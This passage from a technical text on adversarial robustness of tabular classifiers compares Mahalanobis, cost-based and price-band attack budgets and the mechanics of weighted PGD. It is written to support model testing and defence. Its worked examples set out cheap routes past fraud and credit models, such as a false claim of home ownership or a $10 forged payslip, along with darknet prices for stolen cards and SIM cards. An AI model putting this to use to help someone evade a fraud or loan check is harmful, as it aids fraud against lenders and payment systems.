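A list of weights treats each column separately, so it can't distinguish a change that fits the usual pattern between columns from one that breaks it. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the list with a matrix, Ω:

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

If Ω has entries only on its diagonal, this is the weighted norm again. Entries off the diagonal make the size of a change depend on how the columns move together. The main example is Mahalanobis distance,

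√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how each pair varies together. It equals the plain L2 distance after a rotation and rescaling that leaves the columns uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1. So even this budget amounts to choosing a scaler, though one that mixes columns.

If two standardised columns, such as the loan amount and the monthly instalment, have a correlation of 0.9, the inverse of their covariance matrix has 1/0.19 on the diagonal and −0.9/0.19 off it.

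| Change in the two columns | L2 | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.29 |

The loan and instalment usually rise together, so raising both by one standard deviation gives a distance of only 1.03. Raising the loan and lowering the instalment by the same amounts gives 4.47, though the two changes have equal L2 size. Raising the loan alone gives more than twice the distance of raising both, so an attacker can use more of this budget by changing fewer columns.

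Real correlations can be much weaker. The strongest positive correlation Erdemir and colleagues found in the German Credit data was 0.62, between credit amount and payment duration. At that correlation, the first two moves measure 1.11 and 2.29.

Mahalanobis distance assigns larger distances to unusual combinations but doesn't forbid them, so it can't replace a rule such as the repayment formula. It also needs an invertible covariance matrix. A full set of one-hot columns always sums to 1, which makes the matrix singular, so a tester must drop a column or add a small constant to the diagonal. Erdemir and colleagues avoided this in the credit data by dropping unordered categories. They also proved that, for normally distributed data, limiting the Mahalanobis size of a perturbation keeps it from being too improbable. Incomes are far from normally distributed, so the guarantee doesn't directly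 apply to them.

They tried several other choices of Ω. One reverses LowProFool's weighting by dividing one by each column's correlation with the label, so columns that predict the label can change more. For the invented lender, this turns weights of 1 : 3 : 2 into 6 : 2 : 3, and the applicant's extra income falls from $35,800 to $5,500. Another uses Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features, and also lets the important features change more. A mask allows changes only in the features that an attacker can reach.

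The two methods weight features in opposite directions because they have different purposes. LowProFool simulates an attacker who wants to avoid notice, while Erdemir and colleagues wanted to train models to resist attacks. They argue that a defence should prepare for larger changes in the most important features.

They trained networks on rows attacked under each budget and then tested them on rows altered by other attacks. To keep the comparison fair, they set ε for each method so that the training perturbations had about the same average plain L2 norm. The table gives the share of altered rows that each network detected at a mid-range budget for each task. The Mahalanobis version uses the covariance of the class that the attacker wants to imitate.

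| Task | Average L2 size in training | Ordinary training | Plain L2 | Label correlation | Shapley values | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 6.7 | 73.0% | 86.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 89.0% |
| Credit risk | 0.3 | 60.0% | 66.4% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| Twitter spam | 0.3 | 17.5% | 58.3% | 65.0% | 66.5% | 67.9% |

The malware test used real programs with extra bytes added. The credit test used 155 applications altered by LowProFool, so the gap of 2.6 percentage points between plain L2 and Mahalanobis is about four applications. The spam gap is more convincing at this budget, but it isn't consistent. At a training size of 0.7, the Mahalanobis network caught 89.1% of the altered spam rows and the plain L2 network caught 89.6%. In a separate test on malicious PDF files, the Mahalanobis network caught 92.9% and the plain L2 network caught 87.4%.

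Knowing which features the attacker could reach was more useful than any of these statistics. On the Windows malware, the mask gave 92.0% at the same budget. At a training size of 25, it gave 95.8%, compared with 89.0% for Mahalanobis and 88.4% for plain L2.

### Attackers who ignore the correlations

A fraudster need not preserve the correlations in the data. Overstating income while leaving savings and credit limits unchanged may take only one forged payslip, even if the three normally rise together. A Mahalanobis budget counts this as a large change and may rule it out. Unusual combinations are also the least common in a model's training data, so a test that excludes them could miss the model's worst errors.

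Part of the reply is that unusual rows are easier to catch. On this defence, the budget describes a real obstacle only if the lender runs an anomaly detector or has staff who question odd combinations.

In Erdemir and colleagues' spam experiments, training on perturbations that follow the correlations between features did not make the network more vulnerable to attacks that ignore them. When training perturbations averaged 0.3 in size, the Mahalanobis network withstood 61.8% of PGD attacks at ε = 0.5, compared with 30.5% for the network trained under plain L2. It also did better against DeepFool and other standard attacks.

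Some of that advantage may come from larger training perturbations. The two methods' perturbations had the same average L2 size, but the Mahalanobis budget lets individual perturbations exceed it. When the researchers also enforced a plain L2 limit on every perturbation, the figure fell from 61.8% to 47.9%, still well above 30.5%.

This evidence supports Mahalanobis budgets for training but not for measuring robustness. The choice of budget can change a robustness measurement a lot. In the same paper, Erdemir and colleagues took one spam network, trained under plain L2, and counted the rows for which they could prove that no change within ε = 0.3 would alter the decision. They could prove it for 34.7% of rows when they measured changes by plain L2 distance and for 80.2% when they used Mahalanobis distance.

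A tester who uses a Mahalanobis budget should therefore also run an attack that ignores correlations and changes only the fields the attacker can alter. Neither importance nor correlation can determine how far each of those fields may move. Weights in dollars per unit of change address this more directly.

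## Setting the budget in attacker costs

Kireev and colleagues argue that a budget for tabular data should limit the attacker's expense rather than the distance between two rows, because the size of a change in standard deviations doesn't determine whether a fraudster can afford it. Suppose a fraudster gets a stolen-card payment past a fraud detector by changing its amount. An increase from $200 to $201 seems imperceptible. An increase from $200 to $2,000 seems noticeable but does far more damage, and a budget that allows only imperceptible changes leaves it untested.

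Kireev and colleagues recount that early work on adversarial machine learning looked for the cheapest change that evades a classifier. Researchers largely replaced costs with norms after they discovered adversarial examples in image models.

Attacker costs are hard to estimate, but choosing ε for a norm also takes knowledge of the domain, even though the norm itself is easy to compute. A price is also easier to check than a number of standard deviations. For example, a fraud analyst can look up what a stolen card sells for.

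### A price for every change

To calculate c(x, x′), the cost of turning one row into another, Kireev and colleagues add up a separate cost for each of the m fields:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x′₁) + c₂(x₂, x′₂) + … + cₘ(xₘ, x′ₘ)

The attack may use any row x′ with c(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is now an amount of money. Leaving a field unchanged costs nothing. The cost of a change can depend on both the old and the new value, so the formula works for both categories and numbers without an encoding.

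Prices can also depend on direction. For a numeric field, the attacker pays one rate per unit of increase, p⁺, and another per unit of decrease, p⁻:

cost = p⁺ · (increase) + p⁻ · (decrease)

No norm can charge different rates for increasing and decreasing a field, because a norm gives δ and −δ the same size. If the two rates are equal for each numeric field, the cost of the numeric changes is an L1 norm weighted by those rates. As with any L1 budget, the best attack on a linear model then makes the changes that move the score most per dollar.

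Some prices aren't proportional to the size of the change. Home-loan data often include a credit score from an outside agency, which an applicant can raise by "piggybacking", or paying someone with good credit to share an account. Kireev and colleagues assume that each purchase moves a score s, on a scale from 0 to 1, halfway to the maximum. Reaching a score of s′ then costs

$10,000 × log₂( (1 − s) / (1 − s′) )

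Going from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 costs about $23,200 by the formula, although a real applicant would have to make three whole purchases. The researchers concede that the model isn't fully realistic, since agencies don't publish how they calculate scores.

### Where the prices came from

Kireev and colleagues estimated what changes to the data would cost an attacker in three datasets. The Twitter dataset has about 3,400 accounts, and the task is to detect bots. IEEE-CIS has about 600,000 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. HomeCredit has about 300,000 home-loan applications, and the model predicts default. For Twitter, they estimated what accounts, likes and retweets sell for on darknet markets. The table gives their main prices for the other two datasets.

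| Data | Change | Price | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Device type | $0.10 | Software can disguise the device |
| IEEE-CIS | Email domain | $0.20 | Registering an address takes a little longer |
| IEEE-CIS | Type of payment card | $20 | Darknet price of another card |
| HomeCredit | Email flag, day or hour of application | $0.10 | Negligible effort |
| HomeCredit | Income | $1 per extra $1 | Assumed, to illustrate a numeric price |
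| HomeCredit | Phone fields | $10 | Darknet price of a SIM card |
| HomeCredit | Car or home ownership, housing, occupation | $100 | Papers that can change for the application period |
| HomeCredit | Education, family status, children | $1,000 | Forgery or a permanent change of status |

The card and SIM prices are market prices, but the $100 and $1,000 figures are rough guesses at the effort involved, and the price of income is a placeholder.

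The price list also determines which budgets are worth testing. On IEEE-CIS, the researchers used budgets of $1, $3, $10 and $30. A new device type and a new email domain cost $0.30 together, and all three possible changes cost $20.30. The first three budgets therefore allow the same two changes and $30 allows all three, so the four budgets test only two distinct cases. Sorting the possible total costs before the test shows at which budgets new combinations of changes become affordable.

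### Pricing the loan application

The HomeCredit prices can be applied to the invented lender's applicant, who needs to lower a default score of 0.6 to zero, but two prices are missing. Asking for a smaller loan costs the applicant $1 for every dollar not received, and closing an account is assumed to cost $100. The last column replaces the placeholder price of income with a flat $10 for a fake payslip, whatever income it shows.

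| Route to approval | L2 size | Cost at $1 per $1 of income | Cost with a $10 payslip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claim to own a home | 1.41 | $100 | $100 |
| Close nine accounts | 1.64 | $900 | $900 |
| Borrow about $7,700 less | 0.86 | $7,700 | $7,700 |
| Claim $22,200 more income, borrow $2,600 less, close one account | 0.50 | $24,900 | $2,710 |
| Claim $40,000 more income | 0.67 | $40,000 | $10 |

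The mixture in the fourth row has the smallest L2 distance, but at the HomeCredit prices it costs more than the loan is worth. The cheapest route is a false claim of home ownership, which costs $100, or 1/249 as much as the mixture. The false claim has almost three times the L2 distance, so a test with an L2 budget of 0.5 would include the mixture but miss the false claim.

Using the $10 payslip changes only one price, but it makes the most expensive route the cheapest and lowers the budget that the model can withstand from just under $100 to just under $10. The later paper *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) uses that $10 price for a different set of credit applications. The earlier price for $30,000 of extra income is 3,000 times higher.

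### Budgets that depend on the gain

Even a budget in dollars treats all rows alike, though nobody would spend $500 to push through a $50 payment. Kireev and colleagues therefore define g(x), the gain from a successful attack on row x, and τ, the smallest profit the attacker will accept. The attacker goes ahead only if g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ, which gives each row its own budget:

ε(x) = g(x) − τ

Suppose the invented applicant wants $22,000, never intends to repay it and requires a profit of at least $5,000. The budget is $17,000. That covers the first three routes in the table but not the other two, which cost $1 per $1 of income. An applicant who asks for $5,000 or less has no budget, because any spending on the fraud would leave less than the required profit.

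The formula assumes that the attack doesn't change the gain. Counting the money not borrowed as a cost to the applicant keeps that true here. The tester can also account for the reviewer's suspicion, which a pure price list ignores, by reducing the gain by the expected loss from detection. Someone then has to estimate how often reviewers catch each kind of lie.

In the experiments, the gain was the transaction amount for IEEE-CIS, the number of followers for Twitter and the full amount of credit for HomeCredit. The HomeCredit choice assumes that a borrower who lies repays nothing, so it overstates the gain when the borrower repays most of the loan.

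### Searching by score per dollar

To find affordable changes, Kireev and colleagues treat every possible row as a point in a network and link rows that differ in one field. Their attack, Universal Greedy, starts at the original row and examines every linked row within the budget. It moves to the row that raises the model's score most per dollar, and repeats this until the prediction changes. Numeric fields can take only preselected values. The attack needs the model's output score but no gradient, so it also works on tree-based models.

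On the invented lender's model, the search would first choose the SIM card, because verifying a phone lowers the score by 0.3 for $10. It would then add the claim of home ownership for $100, bringing the total to $110. The claim alone would have been enough, so the attack costs $10 more than necessary. With a budget of exactly $100, the search would fail because only $90 would remain after the SIM card, even though the claim alone would succeed within the budget.

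The researchers measured this overspending against a slower search that always finds the cheapest successful row. On TabNet, the greedy attack cost only 1.03 times the minimum on average. Across all three types of model (logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet), it cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, with a median of 1. A few rows cost more than 100 times the minimum, so the greedy result can greatly overstate the cost of attacking an individual row.

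They also compared the graph search with PGD, on TabNet only, running PGD for 100 or 1,000 steps with prices as weights in an L1 budget. The graph search succeeded more often and found cheaper attacks at every budget. This version of PGD changes categories by fractions and applies the lowest price in a field to every category change in that field. Replacing a norm with prices therefore doesn't by itself make a gradient attack strong.

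The table shows the graph search's success rate, averaged over the three model types. In the last column, each row's budget equals its gain, so the attacker only has to break even.

| Data | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Budget equal to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 45.3% at $10 | 56.6% at $30 | 56.2% |
| Twitter bots | 80.2% at $1,000 | 85.4% at $10,000 | 21.6% |

On IEEE-CIS, changing only the device type and email domain was enough for most of the successful attacks. Letting the attacker buy another card raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. The reported success rate with no budget limit is 68.2%, which is hard to explain because $30 already pays for every change, and wider versions of the same search reached only about 56% without a limit.

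In the Twitter results, an attacker with $10,000 could disguise most bots, but this would usually cost more than the account is worth, assuming $1 per follower. The same models therefore look very weak at a fixed budget but fairly strong against an attacker who wants to break even.

Successful attacks on undefended models were profitable on average. With fixed budgets on IEEE-CIS, they earned an average of about $10 to $125 each, depending on the model. Attacks on TabNet earned the most, and almost every row could be turned into a successful one. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was right only 62% of the time before any attack. On HomeCredit, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000, mostly because the loans are large.

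### Training against the wrong budget

Kireev and colleagues also trained TabNet on attacked rows, using the same prices. They compared the results with an ordinary model, which is the most accurate but has no protection, and with a model that blanks out every field the attacker can change. The second model is immune, so a defence is worth having only if it is more accurate than that model.

| Data | Ordinary model | Changeable fields blanked | Guessing |
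|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| HomeCredit | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter, blanking the fields barely reduces accuracy, so the researchers didn't train a defence. On the other two datasets, training with a fixed budget worked while the attacker spent no more than the defender had assumed. Badly underestimating the budget, for example by training at $10 when the attacker had $1,000, left the attacker with a high profit. Overestimating it was also a problem on IEEE-CIS, where training at $30 reduced accuracy so much that blanking the fields was the better choice.

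Two budgets that allow a real attacker the same changes can still produce different defences, because the attack used in training can change a category by a fraction. On IEEE-CIS, changing the card type costs $20, so in training a $10 budget covers half the change and a $1 budget covers a twentieth, although neither would let a real fraudster change the card type.

The defender may also assume a fixed budget when attackers actually care about profit. Fixed-budget training still helped against such attackers on IEEE-CIS but barely helped on HomeCredit, where attackers made a higher average profit against a model trained with a $4,000 budget than against the undefended model.

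One possible reason is that a $4,000 budget is tiny compared with the largest loans. Training at that level makes the model rely less on fields that are cheap to change and more on expensive ones, such as outside credit scores. Someone seeking a $500,000 loan can afford to change those too. Another possible reason is that the researchers averaged profit over successful attacks only. If two attacks would make $100,000 and $500,000 and training stops the smaller one, the average rises from $300,000 to $500,000 even though the attackers make less in total. Multiplying the average profit by the success rate shows whether a defence has helped attackers overall.

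Training with a separate budget for each row, g(x) − τ, was the safer choice because it protected against profit-seeking attackers and also helped against those with a fixed budget. On HomeCredit, even training for attackers who demand a profit of $1 million reduced the attack success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy. Against fixed-budget attackers, training with per-row budgets did better than fixed-budget training when the attacker's budget was large, and worse when it was small.

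These results depend partly on the gain staying fixed. In another test on IEEE-CIS, the researchers let the attacker raise the transaction amount at a cost of $1 for each $1 added. Gain-based training still helped, but stricter training no longer reliably gave more protection.

### A separate price for each category

In the early experiments, any change of email domain cost $0.20. In the later paper, Kireev and colleagues give each categorical field a table of prices, with one entry for every pair of old and new values. A Yahoo address costs $0.12 from an online shop. An EarthLink address costs $50 because it requires a contract with the internet provider. A domain closed to new users has an infinite price. Prices can also depend on the direction of the change. Replacing a paid address with a free one costs $0.10, while the reverse costs $10.

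With one-hot columns, the attacker's cost is again a weighted L1 norm. The original category's column has weight 0, and every other column's weight is the price of switching to that category. A complete switch to EarthLink then costs exactly $50. The new gradient attack, Cat-PGD, also requires the fractions within each field to add up to 1, which the earlier version didn't.

The price steps affected TabNet's accuracy when the researchers trained and attacked it at increasing budgets. Accuracy fell steeply at budgets below $1, where cheap email addresses become affordable, then levelled off, and fell again once the budget covered expensive ones. An expensive address remains useful evidence that a transaction is honest, because few fraudsters will pay for one.

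To protect tree-based models, the researchers first train a neural network to learn category embeddings that make cheap switches between categories harmless. They then merge categories with nearly identical embeddings and train the trees on the result. A tree can't treat two merged categories differently, so switching between them gains the attacker nothing. The table shows accuracy before and under attack on three balanced datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

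| Data and budget | Model | Ordinary: clean / attacked | With embeddings: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | Random forest | 83.6% / 48.0% | 81.0% / 81.0% |
| IEEE-CIS, $10 | LightGBM | 81.2% / 53.9% | 79.3% / 78.5% |
| Bank account fraud, $1 | Random forest | 72.3% / 42.8% | 65.8% / 65.8% |
| Bank account fraud, $1 | LightGBM | 74.1% / 49.2% | 68.1% / 67.5% |
| Card transactions, $100 | Random forest | 78.0% / 55.2% | 73.4% / 66.7% |
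| Card transactions, $100 | LightGBM | 83.1% / 69.9% | 79.6% / 72.5% |

On IEEE-CIS, the random forest lost 2.6 points of ordinary accuracy but gained 33 points of accuracy under attack. The gains were much smaller on the card transactions, where changing the city of a purchase costs $0.10 per kilometre of travel. Training simpler tree models against a plain L1 distance did far worse, with 11.1% accuracy under attack on IEEE-CIS, compared with 66.3% for the same kind of model with embeddings.

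On the bank account data, the $1 budget pays for a new address or a disguised device but not for the $10 payslip, so the 65.8% and 67.5% figures don't show how the models would perform when applicants lie about their income.

### Price bands instead of prices

Often nobody can put a dollar figure on a change, but experts can still rank changes by difficulty. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts each feature into one of four bands (negligible, low, medium or high cost), separately for increases and decreases. Each band has a limit, so feature j can move from xⱼ to any value between xⱼ − lⱼ and xⱼ + hⱼ, where lⱼ and hⱼ are its limits for decreases and increases. When choosing where to split a tree, the training method assumes that rows close enough to the split may cross it.

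One test of budgets based on attacker costs used links posted by Twitter spammers. One of the 25 features counts how many domains share a server that hosts the harmful pages. Raising this count costs the spammer almost nothing, but lowering it means renting more servers from hosts that tolerate crime, so decreases are in the high-cost band. The table compares one set of bands with L-infinity limits. Attack cost is the average weighted sum of changes needed to evade the model, in scaled units rather than dollars.

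| Training | Accuracy | False alarms | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.070 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.10 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.133 |
| Price bands of 0.09, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.090 |

The bands gave a higher attack cost than the narrower L-infinity limit, with half the false alarms. The wider limit gave an even higher attack cost but wrongly flagged 12% of honest links. Some of the bands' advantage may come from a better training algorithm, because the L-infinity models used an older one. On four other datasets, the new algorithm alone multiplied the distance needed to evade boosted trees by 1.25 on average, which is about the ratio of 0.090 to 0.070.

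Chen and colleagues report that their best model raised the attack cost by 10.6 times over ordinary training. Wider bands didn't reliably raise it further. In that model's family, attack cost rose from 0.099 to 0.106 as the bands widened, then fell to 0.034.

Per-feature bands don't limit an attacker's total cost, since the attacker can move every feature to its limit at once. Kireev and colleagues object to them for this reason. Chen's group partly addressed the problem by adding up the costs when they tested the models, though not when they trained them.

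### Costs in recent work

Recent papers that call attacks or defences cost-aware often measure something other than money. Ben-Tov and colleagues put "cost-aware" in the title of their CaFA paper but measure the size and number of changes. Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks*, adopt the cost-and-gain framework by name but count each changed feature as one unit, so their budget is an L0 limit.

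The defended models in Nwokoye and colleagues' study kept between 93.3% and 98.5% accuracy, and the figures were the same whether the attacker could change a tenth of the features or all of them. They acknowledge that this reflects the attack's limited search and doesn't prove the models are resistant. The attack keeps a change only if that change alone causes an error, so it can never find changes that cause an error only in combination. Setting the budget carefully can't correct for this, because the attack doesn't use the budget it is given.

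Time can be a better unit than money when attacks are short-lived. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigns one unit to a change that takes up to a day and four to one that takes weeks, such as making a web domain look established. Most phishing campaigns last less than three days, so attackers mostly lack the time for slow changes. An exhaustive search found the successful attack that used the fewest units for each of 300 phishing sites. The median was two units for all four types of model, from logistic regression to XGBoost. Three features that are quick to change accounted for about 80% to 96% of the changes, depending on the model.

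Allagan and colleagues conclude that a more complex model can't make evasion expensive while cheap changes still work. The proof almost restates the claim, because the median cost can't exceed one unit if half the sites can evade the model for one unit. But it suggests a practical remedy, which is to block the cheap changes. The invented lender could check property records to prevent false claims of home ownership. At the HomeCredit prices, the cheapest fraud would then require a verified phone and five closed accounts, raising its cost from $100 to $510 without retraining the model.

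Monetary budgets are still not standard in fraud benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues describe their L-infinity limit of 0.1 as a stress test rather than a full model of attack costs, and leave monetary and profit-based budgets to future work.

### When the prices are wrong

A defender rarely knows what an attacker pays for each change, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound on the price is enough. If no assumed price is higher than the real one, the tested budget includes every row that a real attacker can afford at ε. A model that withstands every row in the test therefore withstands all of these. Prices that are too low can make a model look weaker than it is, but not stronger.

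A defender who trains on these prices needs them low enough to be safe but high enough to leave the model useful. A price of zero is always a valid lower bound, but training on it would mean protecting against every possible change. This is much like blanking the changeable fields, which reduced accuracy on HomeCredit from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing.

Estimates of an attacker's costs are easily mistaken for lower bounds. A charge of $1 per $1 of income, for example, is not a lower bound if a fake $10 payslip can show any salary. Adding prices across fields can also overstate the cost. HomeCredit has six yes/no fields that compare an applicant's registered, home and work addresses, priced at $100 each. One false registered address could change four of them, and adding their prices would put the cost of that single lie at $400. Kireev and colleagues treated the fields as independent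 for simplicity.

Organised fraud lowers attackers' costs further. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) models fraud rings as businesses that run thousands of fake accounts, seeking a high return. A ring can buy a payslip template once and use it in every application, so the relevant cost is that of one more forged payslip, which may be a few cents rather than $10.

Kireev and colleagues name this dependence on estimates as the main limitation of their work. The defender has to estimate the attacker's aim, prices and budget correctly, as well as the value of each success. They call for more research on what happens when those estimates are wrong, a question the later paper on embeddings leaves out of scope. Until that research is done, a tester can at least rerun the attack with the lowest plausible price for each field and publish the price list with the result.

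## Keeping the attack inside the budget at every step

A weighted budget affects both the step and the projection in the PGD loop. An attack that uses the weights only in the projection still stays within the budget but can waste much of it and make the model look more robust than it is.

### Dividing the step by the weights

Weighting columns is the same as rescaling them, so under a budget ‖w ⊙ δ‖ ≤ ε, the best single step for a gradient g follows the unweighted rules with g ÷ w in place of g. Dividing the result by w gives the change in each feature.

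| Norm | Best step for feature i |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε · sign(gᵢ) / wᵢ |
| L2 | in proportion to gᵢ / wᵢ², scaled to use the whole budget |
| L1 | ε · sign(gᵢ) / wᵢ for the feature with the largest ratio of gradient to weight, ignoring signs, and 0 for the rest |

Suppose the invented lender's staff check income closely, so the tester gives it a weight of 3 and gives the loan amount and open accounts a weight of 1. At ε = 0.5, measured in standard deviations, the best steps are:

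| Norm | Extra income | Cut in loan | Accounts closed | Fall in default score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | $10,000 | $4,500 | 2.75 | 0.70 |
| L2 | $3,500 | $3,700 | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| L1 | none | $4,500 | none | 0.35 |

A field that the attacker can't change has, in effect, an infinite weight, so its step is zero. The program should remove such fields from the gradient before it computes the step. Under L1, if the best field is one of these and the program cancels its change afterwards, the row never moves.

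Suppose the L2 attack steps along the plain gradient and then shrinks the whole change until its weighted size fits the budget. Shrinking keeps the direction, so the change stays proportional to g however many steps the attack takes. On the lender's model, income uses 92% of the squared budget, and the score falls by 0.26 instead of 0.43. The smallest ε that gets the applicant approved appears to be 1.16 but is 0.70.

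A true projection shrinks changes to high-cost features more than changes to low-cost ones, but this only partly makes up for a poor step. In the PGD attack that Kireev and colleagues used for comparison and for training, only the projection accounts for feature costs. The step follows the gradient, scaled so that its absolute entries sum to 1, and each of the n steps has length 2ε/n.

In one example, a linear model has two features, a gradient of (1, 5), costs of (1, 10) per unit of change, and a budget of ε = 1. The first feature raises the score by 1 per unit of cost and the second by only 0.5, so the best attack uses the whole budget on the first and raises the score by 1. With steps that ignore the costs, the attack raises it by 0.59. Running 1,000 steps instead of 10 gives the same result, because the steps get shorter and their total length stays at 2ε. This may be one reason why PGD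 lost to the graph search in the tests on TabNet, although TabNet isn't linear.

The step length also mixes units, since ε is in dollars but the step changes encoded columns. Restating every price and the budget in cents would not change which rows the attacker can afford, but it would make each step 100 times longer.

For L2 and L-infinity, the easiest fix is to multiply each column by its weight, run ordinary PGD on the rescaled columns, and undo the rescaling before each call to the model. The steps then follow the rules in the first table, and the usual unweighted projection works. Weights that differ between increases and decreases need a different projection.

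### Projecting onto a weighted L1 budget by hand

Kireev and colleagues adapted an existing projection method to their prices. It reduces each change by an amount proportional to the feature's weight and stops at zero:

new δᵢ = sign(δᵢ) · max(|δᵢ| − wᵢλ, 0)

The method uses the same λ for all features, chosen so that the total weighted size of the resulting change is exactly ε. For example, the proposed change might be (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), with weights of (1, 2, 4) and ε = 1.

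1. The cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.2, which is over the budget.
2. Dividing each change by its weight gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. A feature keeps some of its change only if this ratio is larger than λ.
3. If all three features kept some change, λ would be (2.2 − 1) / (1² + 2² + 4²) = 0.057. That is more than 0.05, so the third feature returns to its original value.
4. With the other two, λ = (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (1² + 2²) = 0.08. Both ratios are larger, so both features keep some change.
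5. The result is (0.6 − 0.08, 0.4 − 0.16, 0), or (0.52, 0.24, 0), which costs 0.52 + 0.48 = 1.

Dividing the whole change by 2.2 would also bring its norm to 1, but the result would be about one and a half times as far from the proposed change.

If raising a feature uses more of the budget than lowering it by the same amount, the algorithm chooses the weight from the sign of the proposed change. The researchers prove that the projection never reverses this sign, so the chosen weight remains correct.

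The last line of the published algorithm should have |δᵢ|, as in the formula above, instead of δᵢ. As printed, it turns decreases into zeros. If the first entry in the example were −0.6, the printed version would return (0, 0.34, 0.08) instead of (−0.52, 0.24, 0). The lines that sort the ratios and calculate λ also need absolute values. The accompanying proof uses absolute values, so their omission from the listing is probably a mistake.

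The program should also skip the projection when the change already fits the budget. A change of (0.1, 0.1, 0.05) uses only 0.5 of the budget of 1, but the formula would give a negative λ and enlarge the change until it used the whole budget. The feature that uses the most budget per unit of change would move furthest.

### Clipping, rounding and recalculating

After each step, a tabular attack also has to correct the row so that it follows the table's rules, and some of these corrections can push the row back out of the budget.

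Clipping a value to its column's range can't do this if the original row was within range. The original value lies between the limits, so clipping either leaves the new value alone or moves it closer to the original. (A test row that starts outside the training range is the exception.)

The order of projecting and clipping still affects the attack's strength under L2 and L1, where columns share one budget. Suppose an L2 attack with ε = 0.5 proposes a change of (0.6, 0.8), but the first column is only 0.1 from its maximum. Projecting first gives (0.3, 0.4), and clipping then leaves (0.1, 0.4), which has an L2 norm of 0.41. Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.8), and projecting then gives (0.06, 0.50), which uses the full budget.

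Rounding to the nearest whole number can enlarge a change, as happened with the lender's open accounts, while rounding towards the original value can't. Recalculating a column that depends on others can enlarge it too. In the Lending Club data, the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = loan × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

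Suppose the invented lender adds this column, with a standard deviation of $250, and charges 1% a month over 36 months. Cutting the loan request from $22,000 to $17,500 is a change of 0.5 standard deviations, and it lowers the instalment from $731 to $581, a change of 0.60 standard deviations. An attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 could make the first change, but correcting the instalment to match would exceed the budget by a fifth.

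At each iteration, CAPGD, the gradient half of the Constrained Adaptive Attack, projects the row onto the budget and then recalculates the dependent columns. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that the recalculation can break the limit and say that the next iteration corrects it. Nothing follows the last iteration to correct it, so the program that runs the attack then checks the rules, the prediction and the distance. Rows that fail any of the three checks go on to the slower search attack. Over-budget rows therefore don't inflate the published success rates.

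CAPGD may still lose some real successes at the final check. The attack keeps only the row with the highest loss, and it compares losses after the recalculation without checking distance. It could find a valid row within the budget at step 6, then replace it at step 9 with a higher-loss row outside the budget, which the final check would reject. Checking all three conditions inside the loop and storing the best row that passes would avoid this. TabularBench offers a "margin for epsilon", set to 0.05 by default in CAPGD, presumably to aim the attack slightly inside the limit and leave room for corrections.

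Recalculating only once, at the end, would make the distance easier to control, but it can weaken the attack badly. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the recalculation from the loop, TabNet's robust accuracy on the Lending Club data rose from 6.3% to 30.4%, and another network, TabTransformer, went from 27.1% to 38.3%. On their other three datasets, the change made almost no difference. The recalculation handles only rules that set one column equal to a formula. For an inequality, such as the rule that open accounts can't exceed total accounts, the attack subtracts from the loss a penalty that grows with the size of the violation.

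Rounding should come before recalculating the derived columns. If the lender offers loans only in steps of $100 and the attack produces a loan of $17,540, an instalment calculated from that figure would be $1.33 too high once the software rounds the loan to $17,500. The order also matters among derived columns, because a ratio of instalment to income has to be calculated from the new instalment.

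These points suggest the following order for each round of the attack:

1. Remove frozen columns from the gradient, divide by the weights and take the step.
2. Clip each column to its range, then project onto the budget.
3. Round whole numbers and choose whole categories.
4. Recalculate the derived columns.
5. Check the rules, the prediction and the distance on the finished row, and store it if it passes and has the highest loss so far.

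If a row fails only the distance check, the program can reduce the changes to the original fields, repeat steps 3 and 4 and check again.

Some tools keep over-budget rows but give them less weight. In its constrained attacks, AURORA, the testing tool from Silva and colleagues, rounds integer features to whole numbers and restores categorical features to whole categories before measuring distance. A row at its distance threshold counts as a full success, one at one and a half times the threshold as 0.55 of a success, and one at twice the threshold as 0.1. An adjusted success rate of 10% could therefore mean that a tenth of the rows changed class within the threshold, or that every row did so at twice that distance. According to the published description, the extra penalty for invalid categories applies only to rows beyond the threshold, so an invalid row within the threshold from an unconstrained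 attack would still count in full.

### Whether a derived column uses up budget

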